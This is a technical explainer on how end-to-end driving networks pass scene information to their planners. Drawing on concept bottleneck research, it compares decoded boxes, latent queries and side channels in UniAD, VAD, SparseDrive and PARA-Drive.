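# Concept Bottlenecks and Information Leakage in End-to-End Driving Networks

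## How a driving network passes the scene to its planner

An end-to-end driving network is a neural network that turns camera images and other sensor data into a path for the car to follow. The older approach divides this work among separate programs. Perception finds the road and other road users, prediction estimates where they will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers choose what each program passes to the next, usually a list of objects with their positions and speeds. In an end-to-end network, training determines what each part passes on by adjusting all the parts together to improve the final path.

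Early end-to-end driving networks computed a steering angle directly from a camera image. In their review *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that many influential designs now keep structured stages for objects, lanes and occupied space. Such a network can display the scene it is driving through, with boxes around vehicles and lines along lanes. However, the planner, the part that computes the path, often receives internal vectors (lists of numbers) from which other parts of the network compute the display. A correct display therefore does not prove that the car planned its path around the objects shown. Research on concept bottleneck models, which compute their final answer from human-labelled properties, supplies exact terms for the difference between planning from the displayed objects and planning from internal vectors.

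### One frame, from cameras to waypoints

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, a research network that has become a common baseline for later designs. An image network turns the images from six cameras around the car into features, which are vectors that each describe a small region of an image. The network learns during training how to compute the numbers in these vectors, and nobody assigns a meaning to each number.

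The next stage moves this information onto a grid of internal vectors called BEV features, laid out as a bird's-eye view of the scene with the car at the centre. UniAD's grid has 200 by 200 cells, according to the supplement by Hu and colleagues. Each cell covers about half a metre by half a metre and holds 256 numbers, so the grid holds roughly ten million numbers for an area about 100 metres across.

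UniAD fills the grid using the method from *BEVFormer* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022). For each cell, BEVFormer sets up a column of points at several heights above that patch of ground. It uses the known camera positions to calculate where those points would appear in each image, then gathers the image features around those places. It also uses the previous grid, shifted to allow for the car's movement, which helps it estimate speeds and find objects that are mostly hidden.

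The network gathers this information through attention, the standard way for one vector to take in information from others. As *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) defines it, the receiving vector supplies a query, and each vector it draws from supplies a key and a value. The receiving vector gets a weighted sum of the values, with larger weights for keys that better match the query. In symbols, this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of the keys and softmax turns the matching scores into positive weights that add up to one.

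Alongside the grid, which describes places, the network uses latent queries to describe things. Each query is an internal vector assigned to one object, one map element or the car itself. The idea comes from *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020), which describes a detector that starts with a fixed number of learned vectors and uses attention to update each one with information from the image. UniAD starts with 900 queries for objects and uses 300 for map elements such as lanes and crossings. Once an object query has detected a vehicle, it continues to represent that vehicle in later frames.

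The network's first human-readable results, called decoded outputs, come from heads, which are small output networks that compute them from internal vectors. In the 2020 detector, the head has three layers and turns each vector into the coordinates of a box and a class, which can be "no object". UniAD has heads for boxes and for lanes. It computes occupancy by multiplying each object's vector with the vector in each grid cell, which gives the probability that the object covers that cell, both now and for the next two seconds.

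The planner combines the query for the car itself with a vector for the navigation command (left, right or straight on). The combined query attends to the BEV features, and a small final network converts the result into six waypoints, which are planned positions for the car at half-second intervals. The planner does not take the list of boxes as input, but a later step uses the occupancy grid to correct the waypoints.

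### Decoded outputs, latent queries and dense features

The interface is everything the planner receives from the rest of the network when it computes a plan. Its contents vary considerably between designs.

Some planners receive only decoded outputs. For each object they get a position, a size, a heading, a speed and a class, about ten numbers that a person could check against the video. Modular driving systems work this way. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as interpretable but lists lost information and accumulating errors as drawbacks. If perception omits a cyclist from its output, the planner has no other way to take the cyclist into account.

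Other planners receive latent queries. In a network with UniAD's dimensions, the query for each object is a vector of 256 numbers, which includes everything the head used to compute the object's box. The box accounts for only part of what the vector contains. The rest is unlabeled, and the planner can use it too.

A planner with a dense interface receives a whole field of features, usually the BEV grid. BevAD, built by Holtz and colleagues, is a clear example. Its object decoder is used to supervise the grid during training, and its planner does not read the decoder's output. Removing the decoder after training would therefore eliminate the object boxes without changing the waypoints.

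Driving networks commonly give the planner a mixture of decoded outputs and learned features. In *Perception in Plan* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), small heads decode the map and the boxes, while the planner reads image, bird's-eye-view (BEV) and object features. The decoded boxes only help to calculate distances. Planners may also receive ego status, which is the car's own speed, acceleration and steering, as numbers.

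The size of an interface is a poor guide to how readable it is. *BEVCast* (2026) describes one earlier planner that compresses the BEV grid into 16 vectors, and *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) replaces the grid with two readers of 16 queries. These designs aim to reduce computation. In one strong planner with a dense grid, building the grid takes 48.5 million of the network's 80.8 million parameters. Processing 16 unlabelled vectors takes less computation than processing 40,000, but the vectors are no easier for a person to interpret.

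### Imitation learning and auxiliary supervision

Most of these networks learn by imitation. Engineers collect recordings of an expert driver, either a person or a program in a simulator, and adjust the network until its plans resemble what the expert did. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, write the simplest version, behaviour cloning, as the search for weights θ that minimise

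L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

Here sᵢ is one of N recorded situations, aᵢ is what the expert did in it, π_θ is the network, and ℓ measures the difference between the network's action and the expert's. For each weight, training computes a gradient, the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes, and then adjusts the weight slightly to reduce the error. The formula has no separate term for pedestrians or lanes, so a plan that matches the expert's gets the same low error whichever features of the scene produced it.

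Auxiliary supervision means training the network to produce labelled intermediate outputs as well as the plan. UniAD, for example, is trained to reduce the sum of its errors in tracking, mapping, motion forecasting, occupancy and planning. Guan and colleagues consider such auxiliary tasks one of the main reasons modern systems work.

A comparison by Hu and colleagues shows that the benefit of auxiliary tasks depends on how they connect to the planner. Trained on planning alone, the network missed the recorded path by 1.131 metres on average and had a collision rate of 0.773%. Connecting all the other tasks in UniAD's way reduced these figures to 1.004 metres and 0.430%. Putting the same tasks on separate heads beside the planner gave 1.154 metres and 0.941%, slightly worse than planning alone. The two versions with auxiliary tasks tracked vehicles almost equally well (0.356 against 0.358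 on the standard score) and marked out lanes equally well. Their forecasts differed, so their displays were not identical, but their collision rates differed by a factor of two even though their boxes and lanes were of almost the same quality.

Guan and colleagues also distinguish auxiliary tasks that engineers use only in training from outputs that remain visible when the car drives. The planner may not use even the visible outputs, such as the bounding boxes that a detection head can keep producing while the car drives.

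Engineers pass vectors instead of boxes partly because of gradients. Training can use an error in the plan to improve the perception stage only if the gradient can travel back through every step in between. A box's coordinates vary smoothly with the vector behind them, but the choice of which boxes to keep does not. A detector keeps the candidates whose scores exceed a threshold and drops the others, and a tiny change in a weight usually leaves that selection unchanged. Hu and colleagues describe boxes as a non-differentiable representation that is hard to integrate into a planner. They add that queries gather information from a wider area than a box does, which reduces the effect of earlier mistakes.

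Selection also discards information about uncertain objects. When driving, UniAD accepts a new object only if it scores above 0.4, so a candidate that scores 0.39 is left off the list. The evidence for it stays in the BEV features, where the planner may still use it. Selection can lose details of appearance too. A box with a position and a size cannot represent a blinking indicator or a pedestrian's turned head, but a vector of 256 numbers might well do so.

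Companies with cars on the road have moved in the same direction. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla scrapped its older code in favour of an end-to-end architecture. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes learned vectors as a "rich interface" between the parts of its model, which also outputs objects and road elements for safety checks and simulation. Waymo (2026) describes a separate onboard system that monitors every path the main system proposes.

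### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test the network receives recorded sensor data and proposes a path, and the tester compares that path with the one the human driver took. The network never moves the car. The usual measure is the displacement error, or L2, the straight-line distance in metres between a planned position (x̂, ŷ) and the recorded position (x, y):

L2 = √((x̂ − x)² + (ŷ − y)²)

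On nuScenes, a public collection of about 1,000 short drives, UniAD's L2 error was 0.48 metres one second ahead and 1.65 metres three seconds ahead. L2 figures from different papers may not be comparable. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) points out that some research groups take the error at the stated second, while others average it over the time up to that second, which gives lower numbers.

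A planner can also achieve a low L2 error with very little information about the scene, since a car mostly continues its recent motion. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) examined this weakness. According to Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, the 2024 paper showed that a simple network given only speed and acceleration, and no boxes, could match the best open-loop results on nuScenes.

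In a closed-loop test, the network controls the car, so its small errors change the situations it faces next. In most simulators, the other vehicles also respond to it. Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop test, runs 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian.

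Wang and colleagues compared L2 error with Bench2Drive driving score for seven planners. UniAD had the lowest L2 error, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest driving score, 37.72. The planner with the best driving score, 65.89, had an L2 error of 0.92 metres. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with a higher driving score. With only seven planners, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. They found much closer agreement (0.90, over eight planners) between the Bench2Drive score and NAVSIM, an intermediate test that replays recorded traffic and checks a four-second plan for collisions, road boundaries and progress.

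Changing the interface can improve a planner's driving score while barely affecting its open-loop error. Holtz and colleagues trained planners on a grid of 10,000 BEV cells and then on a version masked and compressed to 375 vectors. The driving score rose from 66.86 to 82.62, while the open-loop error fell only from 1.45 to 1.43 metres. They suspect that the planner with the full grid had memorised visual landmarks that happened to coincide with certain actions in training. Its attention often fell on distant or hidden places irrelevant to the manoeuvre, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

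### Information in bits

Comparing a box with the vector behind it calls for a measure of how much each of them conveys. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Suppose that someone sees the coin land and reports the result, and that the report is right nine times out of ten. A listener who has heard the report still has some uncertainty, that of a 90/10 gamble, which comes to 0.47 bits. The mutual information between coin and report is the reduction:

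I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. A report that was always right would carry one bit of information about the coin, and a report made at random would carry none.

If a head computes the box from a latent query alone, the box cannot carry more information than the query about whether the car ahead is about to pull out, and it may carry much less. For example, the car's indicator light might add half a bit of this information to the query and none to the box. In the literature on concept bottlenecks, leakage is information that a representation holds beyond the true value of its label.

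Mutual information measures how much a planner could get from a vector, but not how much it does get or whether that changes the path. Hu and colleagues show a scene in which UniAD's tracker missed a stationary car in two successive frames and a fast-approaching car in the first of them, while the planner's attention was strong at both cars. They take this as a sign of robustness. The planner was evidently drawing on parts of the scene that the display had left out, although attention weights show only where it gathered information, not how different the path would have been without it. Conversely, the display may show every vehicle in its place while the path follows from the car's own speed and a familiar-looking junction, so a correct box on the screen does not establish that the plan used it.

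## What a concept bottleneck model is

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts a set of human-labelled properties, called concepts, and then computes its final answer from those predictions alone. A network for identifying birds might predict wing colour and beak shape, then determine the species from these without using the photograph again. A person who reads the predicted concepts therefore sees the same numbers that the rest of the network uses, which is not true of most driving displays.

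Researchers built early versions of concept bottleneck models in 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but end-to-end networks soon became more accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea with modern networks and gave it its standard form.

### The encoder and the predictor

Each training example has an input x (such as a photograph), a correct final answer y, and the true values c = (c₁, …, c_k) of k concepts. The model has two parts. An encoder g computes predicted concepts ĉ = g(x), and a predictor f computes the final answer from them:

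ŷ = f(ĉ) = f(g(x))

Because f receives only ĉ, the model must assign two photographs to the same species if they produce exactly the same ĉ, however different they look.

This condition applies to the predicted concepts, which can differ from the true ones. An annotator labels a black wing with a 1, while the encoder may output 0.93 for one black wing and 0.88 for another. Leakage is possible because the predictor can respond to that difference, which the label doesn't record.

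An ordinary network is easy to convert into this form. Koh and colleagues resize one layer to output one number per concept, and add a training penalty for the difference between each number and its label. The model needs concept labels only during training.

### Independent, sequential and joint training

In joint training, the encoder and predictor learn together by minimising a combined loss:

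L = Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

Here i runs over the training examples and j over the concepts. L_Y measures the error in the final answer, L_C the error in a concept, and λ sets how much the concept errors count. The predictor f takes the encoder g's current predictions as input, and the gradient of the final error passes back through f into g. Training can therefore move the predicted concepts away from their labels if this improves the final answer. With λ = 0, the concept labels have no influence, and the model is an ordinary end-to-end network.

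Sequential training first trains the encoder using only the concept labels, then trains the predictor on the encoder's predictions. The predictor can learn to compensate for the encoder's consistent mistakes, such as often missing faint stripes, but the error in the final answer never changes the encoder.

Independent training produces the same encoder but trains the predictor on the true concepts. The two parts are combined only when the model is in use. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes how the predictor then receives estimated probabilities, although it was trained only on true values. For example, it may receive a concept value of 0.6, which did not occur in its training data.

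### The bird and X-ray experiments

Koh and colleagues tested all three regimes on two tasks. The first was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour. The second was to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The X-ray error is the root mean square error (RMSE), the typical size of a mistake, measured in grades.

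| Model | What the predictor reads in training | Bird species error | X-ray RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concepts | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | Predictions from a finished encoder | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | Predictions from an encoder still in training | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard network | A layer of the same size with no concept labels | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Multitask network | Features that also have to predict the concepts | 16.2% | 0.425 |

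The bottleneck did not increase error on the X-rays, where radiologists use the same ten features to assign a grade. On the birds, it added 2.4 percentage points of error with joint training and more than six with the other regimes. The bottleneck models got only 3.1% to 3.4% of the bird concepts wrong.

More recent results on the same bird collection show a much larger drop in accuracy from using a bottleneck. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, report 91.9% accuracy for a network without concepts, 70.8% for a jointly trained concept model and 63.9% for an independently trained one. On a collection of animal pictures, the network without concepts reached 89.3% and the joint model 87.6%. The drop evidently varies a great deal with the data and the training set-up.

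A bottleneck can also make a network less dependent on irrelevant scenery. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network had an error of 62.7%, and the joint model had an error of 48.2%. Several species share each concept, so black wings appeared against many backgrounds during training, and the encoder was less likely to associate them with any one. Koh and colleagues caution that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily give this protection. Holtz and colleagues suspected a similar shortcut in their driving planner.

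### Correcting a concept at test time

A user can correct a concept bottleneck model while it is in use. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, they can replace the predicted value ĉⱼ with the true value cⱼ and run the predictor again. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) lists this intervention on the predicted value separately from editing the raw input to change the concept itself, such as by repainting a wing in a photograph.

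Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist by taking true values from the labels. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model had the lowest error of the three regimes, although its error had been slightly higher than the others' before any correction. Its predictor had been trained on true concepts, so the corrected values matched its training inputs.

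Correcting a model's concepts can also make its final answer worse, which is called intervention harm. Koh and colleagues trained a joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01, which gave concept errors little weight. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true values slightly increased the error, because the predictor had learned to use values that matched the labels only loosely.

How well corrections work also depends on the form of the predictor. They were less effective with a single linear layer than with three layers, even though the models were about equally accurate beforehand. Accurate concepts and answers therefore do not guarantee that a correction will work well. Koh and colleagues could not explain the difference.

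Corrections also helped on the birds, but Koh and colleagues call those results optimistic. Because the original annotations were noisy, they used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same concept values. A simulated correction therefore supplies the values typical of the bird's species, which may be more useful than an accurate description of the bird in the picture. The simulation also assumes an expert who never makes a mistake.

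### Hard, soft and embedding concepts

A hard concept is a 0 or a 1, usually obtained by checking whether the predicted probability exceeds 0.5. Ten hard concepts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so they can convey at most ten bits to the predictor.

Hard concepts discard the encoder's uncertainty, which can be useful. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) built a dataset in which the concept was impossible to determine for one of the two classes. A model with hard concepts classified 51.9% of cases correctly, close to chance. A model with soft concepts classified 99.7% correctly, because uncertainty about the concept was a strong sign of the class where it couldn't be determined. Hard concepts reached 95.2% when the researchers averaged many predictions, switching off random parts of the encoder each time. UniAD's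 detection threshold discards uncertainty in the same way.

A soft concept is a probability, or the raw score behind it. This score is called a logit and can be any number. The sigmoid function turns a logit ℓ into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 3 gives about 0.95. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses "soft" only for jointly trained models that pass on probabilities, and "logit" for those that pass on logits.

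Correcting a concept is harder when the predictor reads logits, because a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. In their sequential and joint bird models, Koh and colleagues set the logit of a true concept to the 95th percentile of its values in training, and the logit of a false concept to the 5th percentile. They also trained a joint model whose predictor read probabilities. Corrections worked better in that model, but its error without corrections was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that used logits.

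An embedding represents each concept with a whole vector. In the design from Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, the encoder computes two vectors for concept i: ĉᵢ⁺ for when the concept is present and ĉᵢ⁻ for when it is absent. A small scoring layer reads a probability p̂ᵢ from the pair, and the predictor receives a mixture:

ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) ĉᵢ⁻

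Suppose the model gives "white wings" a probability of 0.1, but a person knows the wings are white. The person sets p̂ᵢ to 1, and the predictor receives ĉᵢ⁺ instead of the mixture. The predictor learns to respond to this change from random corrections during training.

The encoder computes ĉᵢ⁺ from each photograph, so two birds with white wings can have quite different "white wings" vectors, even after a correction. In one experiment with 28 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, the predictor received 448 numbers instead of the 28 that a soft model would have passed on. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that embeddings matched or beat networks without concepts, and did much better than hard and soft concepts when the labels left out information the task needed. Parisini and colleagues object that the predictor works from the vectors, while the person sees only the probabilities.

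### Scoring functions and hybrid models

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes these designs with one general form. The encoder computes a vector ĉᵢ of m numbers for each concept. A scoring function s reads the concepts from the vectors, and the predictor reads the vectors themselves:

p̂ = s(ĉ), ŷ = f(ĉ)

In a soft model that passes on probabilities, m is 1 and s leaves the number unchanged, so the person reads the same number that the predictor receives. In an embedding model, the person reads the score but the predictor receives the vector. A driving network that plans from latent queries is much like an embedding model, with the query as the vector, the head as the scoring function and the box as the score.

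To correct a concept in this general form, the user changes ĉᵢ so that its score has the chosen value. If s is invertible, exactly one vector has that score. Otherwise, many vectors may have the same score, and the user needs a rule for choosing one, such as the swap to ĉᵢ⁺.

A hybrid model gives the predictor an additional input:

ŷ = f(ĉ, ψ(x))

Here ψ(x) is a vector that the network computes from the input without any concept labels. It is a side channel through which information from the input can reach the answer without passing through the concept representations. Two photographs with identical concepts can therefore receive different answers, so a hybrid model does not meet the original bottleneck condition.

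Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested side channels as a way to supply missing concepts. Side channels can recover the lost accuracy, but they can also make concept corrections ineffective. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that correcting concepts in their hybrid models barely changed accuracy. Koh and colleagues had anticipated that a side channel may carry its own version of a concept, which stays the same when someone corrects the labelled version.

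Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on its side channel. They replace the side channel's content with values independent of the current input, then count how often the model's answer stays the same. A score of 100% means removing the side channel never changes the answer. The models they trained for accuracy alone relied heavily on their side channels.

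Side channels remain common because removing them can lower performance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model with a concept layer and an unlabelled remainder. Without the remainder, the model's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36, so the developers kept the remainder. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) models the correlations between the concepts and the side channel's variables, so that correcting a concept also shifts the variables related to it.

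### Completeness

A set of concepts is complete if, once their true values are known, the input adds nothing useful for the final answer. In terms of mutual information, the condition is

I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,X) = 0

C stands for the true concepts, X for the input and Y for the correct answer. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer given the concepts, and the second is the uncertainty given both the concepts and the input.

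A task from Mahinpei and colleagues shows how to calculate I(Y;X|C). Three independent numbers are each equally likely to be positive or negative, and the answer is "yes" if at least two are positive. The three signs form a complete set of concepts. Suppose the set contains only the first two. Half the time they agree and determine the answer. The other half they differ, and the answer depends on the third sign, which has 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits. If the input reveals the third sign, it removes all of that uncertainty, so I(Y;X|C) = 0.5 bits, which a predictor that uses only the two true signs cannot recover.

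Real inputs are too complicated for such a calculation. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced completeness as a score for concepts. It estimates completeness by training a small network on the concept scores and measuring that network's accuracy.

A complete set of concepts does not guarantee an accurate model. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues treat the 112 bird concepts as complete, which is plausible because every bird of a species has the same labels. Yet the joint model of Galliamov and colleagues was 21 percentage points less accurate than a network without concepts. Its concept accuracy was 95.6%, or about five wrong concepts per photograph.

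The predictor may also be too simple to compute the answer from a complete set of concepts. In Debot and Marra's example, the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. The two concepts determine the answer, but a linear predictor cannot compute it. A hybrid model with a linear predictor would therefore still need its side channel.

Espinosa Zarlenga considers incomplete concept sets normal, since people rarely know in advance every concept a task will need. In driving, a set of boxes that leaves out indicator lights is incomplete whenever a light helps determine the right path. Researchers disagree about whether a model should receive the missing information in unlabelled form.

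### Auxiliary supervision, probes and information bottlenecks

Auxiliary supervision can use the same labels and the same kind of loss as a joint concept bottleneck, but the network is connected differently. When concepts are purely auxiliary, the network computes them and the answer in parallel from shared features, so changing a predicted concept does not change the answer. Koh and colleagues' multitask network, which was built this way, had the lowest error on bird classification, though users could not correct its answers by changing its predicted concepts.

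A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a finished network's internal vectors. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear version, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a layer. Koh and colleagues used linear probes to look for the bird concepts in their standard network. The probes got 9.3% of the concepts wrong, while the bottleneck models got 3.4% or less wrong.

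Even an accurate probe shows only that information is present in a representation. Later stages of the network may never use it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. In an experiment with artificial data, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could recover a property well above chance even when it was random noise with no bearing on the task. A probe also does not show how to correct one concept in the network's vectors without changing anything else.

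An information bottleneck limits how much a representation contains. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, looked for a short code Z that preserves as much information as possible about Y while discarding the rest of X. The usual objective is to minimise

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

where β sets how much the information about Y is worth. The first term penalises everything that the code retains about the input. The loss of a concept bottleneck model has no such term. It rewards each representation for predicting its concept, and puts no price on anything else the representation holds. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a concept's representation could in the worst case encode the entire input and still satisfy this training goal.

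Two groups add the missing penalty. Almudévar and colleagues train each representation to be predictable from its concept's true value, which discourages the representation from encoding other information. Galliamov and colleagues penalise the information that the predicted concepts carry about the input. On the bird data, their penalty raised the joint model's accuracy from 70.8% to about 72.7%, still far below the 91.9% of the network without concepts.

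## What the planner reads in real driving networks

A network has a concept bottleneck only if it computes its final answer from the predicted concepts alone. To check this in a driving network, an engineer has to trace every route by which information about the scene can reach the waypoints, including memory of earlier frames and any adjustment made after the planner has finished. The research networks UniAD, VAD, SparseDrive and PARA-Drive can all display vehicles and lanes, but none has a concept bottleneck. In three of them, however, some decoded output influences the path while the car is driving.

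### UniAD

UniAD's planner starts from the query that represents the car itself. In the earlier forecasting stage described by Hu and colleagues, this query attends to the object queries, the map queries, and the BEV features around the car's predicted endpoint. The planner does not attend to the object or map queries directly, so their information reaches it only through the car's query. The planner also attends to the BEV grid, which gives it information about the scene that has not passed through the object or map queries.

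Li, Yu and colleagues point out in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that the released version of UniAD uses ego status to build the BEV grid, before the planner runs. UniAD also carries information from earlier frames through the previous grid and the queries of tracked objects. It drops a tracked object only after the object's detection score has stayed below 0.35 for two seconds, according to the supplement by Hu and colleagues.

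Some decoded outputs affect the plan indirectly. Detection scores decide which object queries go on to the forecasting stage, and predicted positions influence what each query attends to there. The occupancy grid has a direct effect. Once the planner has produced its waypoints τ̂, an optimiser searches for a path τ that minimises

f(τ) = λ₁ ‖τ − τ̂‖ + λ₂ Σₜ D(τₜ, Ôₜ)

The first term keeps the new path close to the planned one. In the second, Ôₜ is the predicted occupancy at time t, and D adds a bell-shaped penalty of width σ for each occupied cell near the waypoint. With Hu and colleagues' settings (λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 5, σ = 1), an occupied cell σ from the waypoint adds about 1.2 to the cost, and one 3σ away adds about 0.02. The optimiser runs only when the car drives, so training never adapts the network to it. The predicted occupancy depends on the vectors of tracked objects, so a car the tracker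 misses adds no occupied cells for the optimiser to avoid.

Three groups compared UniAD with and without this correction, and all found that it moves the path away from the human driver's. Li, Yu and colleagues found that it raised the average L2 error from 0.66 to 0.77 metres. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) reported a rise from 0.61 to 0.73 metres in *SparseDrive*, and Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues reported a rise from 0.74 to 0.83 metres in *PARA-Drive*.

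The groups disagree about collisions. Li, Yu and colleagues found slightly fewer with the correction (0.51% instead of 0.62%), while the other two found more than twice as many (0.61% instead of 0.25%, and 0.40% instead of 0.16%). Differences in how they counted collisions may explain this. Weng and colleagues showed that under UniAD's original counting method, which used a coarse grid and ignored which way the car was facing, even the recorded human drives had a collision rate of 0.38%.

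The correction also does not account for the road. Li, Yu and colleagues found that it raised the rate at which planned paths crossed a road boundary from 1.72% to 7.83%. *LaWanle* (2026) traces another fault to the cost function, which has no term linking one waypoint to the next, so the optimiser can move a single waypoint by more than a metre and leave a kink in a smooth curve. Li, Yu and colleagues argue that an optimiser that accounted for every relevant factor would resemble a traditional planner, which end-to-end driving was meant to replace.

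*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) tested such a replacement by running a textbook planner on UniAD's decoded outputs alone. UniAD's own planner hit a car in 182 runs, and in 31 of these the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception. With a stationary car in the way, the textbook planner raised the score from 26.6 to 45.4. It brought no gain against cars that steered towards the test vehicle, because UniAD did not forecast the turn. The textbook planner also left the route more often in turns, because the predicted road often lacked the branch it needed and it had no other source of that information.

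### VAD

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VAD*, took away the planner's direct access to the BEV grid. VAD still builds the grid, and 300 object queries and a set of map queries draw information from it. A query for the car then attends to the object queries, which gives q′, and next to the map queries, which gives q″. A small network computes the waypoints:

waypoints = PlanHead([q′, q″, s], r)

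Here r is the route command and s is the ego status, which is optional.

The planner receives object queries that have no box on the display. *Hint-AD* (2024), which adapts VAD, notes that there is one object vector per query rather than per detected object. For its own use, it keeps only the vectors with a score above 0.5. On a street with 20 vehicles, about 280 of the vectors available to VAD's planner would have no box.

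In VAD, one kind of decoded output does affect planning while the car drives. The network encodes the predicted positions of objects and map elements and uses them in the attention keys. A wrong position can therefore change how much weight an object's query vector gets, but the information the planner takes from the object still comes from that vector.

VAD's best-known use of decoded outputs applies only in training. Jiang and colleagues add three penalties, for planned paths that come too close to other vehicles, come too close to the road boundary, or point away from the lane direction. For vehicles, the penalty at each moment is

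δ − d if d < δ, and 0 otherwise

where d is the distance to the nearest forecast vehicle and δ is the safety distance, 1.5 metres to the side and 3 metres ahead or behind. The three penalties together reduced the collision rate from 0.28% to 0.22% and the L2 error from 0.76 to 0.72 metres. They did so by changing the network's weights. On the road, VAD does not check its path against the displayed vehicles and lanes, and a path that runs through a displayed car incurs no penalty.

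For closed-loop tests in a simulator, Jiang and colleagues added a separate image network that classifies the traffic light from a crop of the upper middle of the front view. The planner receives that network's whole feature map, including anything it encodes about the rest of the crop.

### SparseDrive

SparseDrive represents each object with a vector and a box, without using a BEV grid. The box consists of 11 numbers that describe the object's position, size, heading and velocity. The network refines the box over several layers, using the current version to decide where in the images to gather more information. The planner receives both the readable box and the vector, so it can also use anything the vector contains.

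In SparseDrive, the query for the car itself starts as the average of a coarse feature map from the front camera. Sun and colleagues chose this because the cameras cannot see the car they are mounted on, and because the feature map can make up for obstacles that the detector misses. The feature map is thus a deliberate side channel. When they started the car's query from random values and set its box to zero, the L2 error rose from 0.61 to 0.63 metres and the collision rate from 0.08% to 0.11%. SparseDrive also stores the vectors of each object and of the car over several frames. Removing the planner's access to this history had a larger effect in the same test, raising the error to 0.77 metres and the collision rate to 0.16%.

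Sun and colleagues did not give the planner the car's measured speed, because of the ego-status problem described below. Instead, the network predicts the car's speed and carries the prediction over to the next frame.

SparseDrive uses decoded forecasts in a final step, after it has computed and scored several candidate paths for each route command. This step sets the score to 0 for any candidate that would collide with another road user's forecast path, then selects the highest-scoring candidate. This reduced the collision rate from 0.12% to 0.08% with almost no change in L2 error. Unlike UniAD's optimiser, the step never changes a path, so the result is always one the planner proposed. It cannot help when an object is undetected and so has no forecast, or when every candidate collides and all the scores are 0.

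### PARA-Drive

PARA-Drive trains its mapping, forecasting and occupancy heads alongside the planner, but the planner does not use their outputs. The planner receives the BEV features and the route command, and can also take ego status and the car's past path. Engineers can therefore switch the other heads off while the car is driving, or run them less often for display and safety checks, without changing the planned path. With all of them off, the network runs 2.77 times as fast as UniAD.

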